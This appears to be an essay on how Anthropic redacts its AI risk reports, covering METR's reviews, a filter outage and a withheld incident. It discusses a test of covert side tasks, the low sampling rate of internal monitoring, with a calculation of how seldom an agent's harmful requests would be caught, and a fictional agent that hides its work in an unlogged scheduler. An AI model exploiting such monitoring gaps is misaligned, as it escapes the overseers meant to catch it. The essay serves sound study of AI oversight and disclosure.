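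Anthropic's private answers to METR's questions mattered more. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that reward seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic human review suggested that the unscanned environments were no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed problems with a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR found that slightly reassuring, but it also thought undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments were slightly more likely as a result.

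Anthropic's report left out both facts, and neither omission counted as a redaction. The public learned of them because METR asked more than two dozen questions and included the answers in its review. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have put either fact in the report.

### METR's review of the February Risk Report

METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), shows the difference between redacting evidence and leaving it out even more clearly. In that section of the February report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate scientific research and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. Anthropic didn't ask METR to judge any redactions in that section, but according to METR, the argument depended substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

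METR saw some of the non-public evidence. Anthropic gave it an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey, with details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers. METR also drew on its earlier review, including the five redacted passages. It did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of the report.

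The survey mattered most because Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Sixteen employees answered. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

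Five employees had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question again. METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR recommends its original review over a version updated for Anthropic's expected corrections.

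METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of such automation. METR said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report.

A review like this can establish that a company's summary matches the documents behind it and catch mistakes that no public reader could find. Someone with only the February report could not have known about the missing answer. However, the reviewer mostly sees what the company chooses to supply. For example, METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees, but it couldn't read the messages to rule this out.

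Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could say if Anthropic had done so. Anthropic redacted nothing. Because the two organisations were still trying out the process, Anthropic could also veto publication of the whole review. METR wants to limit this power to redactions in future.

A veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, since readers see only the ones the company allowed. Anthropic could hardly have vetoed this review without people noticing, because METR was free to tell them that it was reviewing the report. Anthropic also let METR publish its finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It's less clear what Anthropic would have done if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

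### Eleven months without filters

METR didn't review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. One of the ratings there was wrong because the biological weapons filters were still off on the platforms that Anthropic's outside workers used. Anthropic hadn't redacted this, because it didn't yet know the filters were off and hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk.

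Anthropic published a detailed account in August, after the repair. The Next Web reports that a software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have caught, so nobody reviewing the logs could have noticed the problem. About 133 million exchanges passed through the platforms in those eleven months. Many of the outside vendors that had vetted the workers couldn't reliably screen out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

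To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' safety. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the safety-testing transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had a possible harmful use as well as a legitimate one.

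These figures let an outsider check Anthropic's reasoning and find its weak points. The 62 transcripts amount to about one in every two million exchanges. But nobody would have read a harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The Next Web says the search covered every message sent during the period, while rud.is describes the material as the transcripts Anthropic had retained. The search couldn't have covered any transcripts Anthropic had deleted.

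Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low and said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the new rating as low but not negligible.

Better rules on redaction would not have exposed this gap in February, because even the complete report gave an honest but mistaken account of the filters. A reviewer might have found the gap by asking Anthropic to list every route to its models and show that the filters were running on each one, but testing the system this way takes much longer than reading a report.

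### The incident that Anthropic left out

In the same August report, Anthropic redacted another incident completely. Readers know it may be important because Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review the draft section on misaligned models. The model had access to internal chat channels, internal documents and the company's code, and it spent 24 minutes checking whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what Anthropic knew.

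The model first acknowledged that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the section candid and largely faithful to what Anthropic believed internally, but called one part more reassuring than the full record supported. According to Clubic, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed for a collection of alignment research. The model also objected to the redaction of the incident, which it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

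Anthropic printed the review and called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. In The Next Web's account, Anthropic said nothing similar about the third criticism, which concerned the redaction, and the incident stayed out of the report.

Zvi says the incident is redacted "for now" and refers readers to a passage that Anthropic lists in the table of contents under evaluations of its automated monitoring. The incident may therefore involve the monitoring, but that is only a guess.

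The model's review is good evidence that the redaction deserves a second look by someone independent, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic was wrong. The model had searched internal records that METR has never described seeing, and it criticised the company that made it. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, set the question and decided to print the answer. Anthropic may also have had a legal or security reason for the redaction that the model missed or undervalued in 24 minutes.

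The redaction also wouldn't have made an external review mandatory. A safety researcher would very likely consider such an incident important, which counts towards the report being "significantly redacted". But the requirement applies only to highly capable models, and Anthropic had concluded that it didn't have one.

Zvi also worries about the safety failures that the August report leaves out. Anthropic describes the ones it includes as a representative sample, so readers can't tell how many others there are or how serious they are. Zvi is still glad that Anthropic disclosed so many embarrassing mistakes it could have kept quiet about.

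### How to redact a safety document

Suppose Fenwick, the fictional developer, discovers that one of its AI agents has been avoiding the company's logs. Fenwick could describe the incident in its risk report in three ways.

| Version | What Fenwick prints |
|---|---|
| Full | "Jobs sent through our old scheduler leave no log. On 3 March an agent noticed this and moved its work there for six days." |
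| Abstract | "An agent noticed a gap in our logging and moved its work there for six days. An engineer found it by chance. We will close the gap by 1 June and then publish the details." |
| Blank | "Redacted for public safety." |

A safety researcher learns almost everything useful from the abstract version, namely that the agent recognised the gap, used it for nearly a week, and escaped the automated checks. Another agent reading it learns that a gap exists, but not where it is. The blank version hides the location equally well, but it also hides the agent's behaviour.

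Fenwick's abstract version follows most of the norms that the real cases support. The simplest norm is to say that something is missing and why. In August, Anthropic partly followed it in its list of ten security controls for model weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had redacted caveats on six of the controls, but not which six. Hiding which controls have caveats makes sense, because an attacker would start with those. But a reader can't tell whether the caveats are trivial or make a control nearly useless. Anthropic could have added a sentence on how serious they are, and an outside reviewer could have confirmed that assessment.

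A writer should also keep the finding while removing the means of exploiting it. Anthropic did this quite well with its internal monitoring, withholding the specific weaknesses but publishing how much traffic it samples. For example, it samples 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. rud.is points out that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all took place on traffic sampled at 0.2%. If Anthropic sampled requests independently at that rate, it would have about a 2% chance of sampling any of an agent's ten harmful requests. When Anthropic redacted the incident, it removed the finding as well, and Claude was in effect asking to restore it by proposing an abstract version.

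US Customs and Border Protection went much further when it released model cards that were almost entirely blacked out. A border agency can have good reason to hide which signals lead to an inspection, because smugglers could learn to avoid them. But a model card contains much more, such as an overall error rate, which would help a smuggler little but would clearly be useful to a traveller whom the system wrongly flags or a member of Congress deciding whether to fund it. When nearly the whole card is blacked out, readers can't tell which passages needed protection.

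The filter gap supports publishing details after a fix, but Anthropic was slow to publish them. The filters were running again by April, and the account came out on 14 August. Some of the delay may have been necessary because Anthropic had to search a huge number of conversations. Meanwhile, anyone relying on the February report had a risk rating that was too low. A company that finds such an error should correct the rating as soon as the problem is fixed, without waiting for the next scheduled report.

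Some redactions don't depend on a pending fix, so they need a date for reconsideration, which Anthropic's policy doesn't set. If the August incident is redacted only temporarily, nobody outside the company can tell when the redaction will end. Anthropic could list its earlier redactions in each regular Risk Report and state which ones it still needs. This would also help with commercial secrets, since technical details of an old model may lose their value once its successors are out.

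Letting an outsider read the full text is the best protection against a company that redacts to avoid embarrassment. METR reviewed the five redacted passages without leaking them, and its review gave the public a good reason to stop worrying about them. But METR learned more from asking questions than from reading the redacted text. An outside reviewer should therefore be able to ask for evidence that the company left out of its report. The reviewer should also be able to publish its opinion without the company's permission. For the redacted incident, the Trust could already arrange much of this under Anthropic's current policy by requesting a review of that section.
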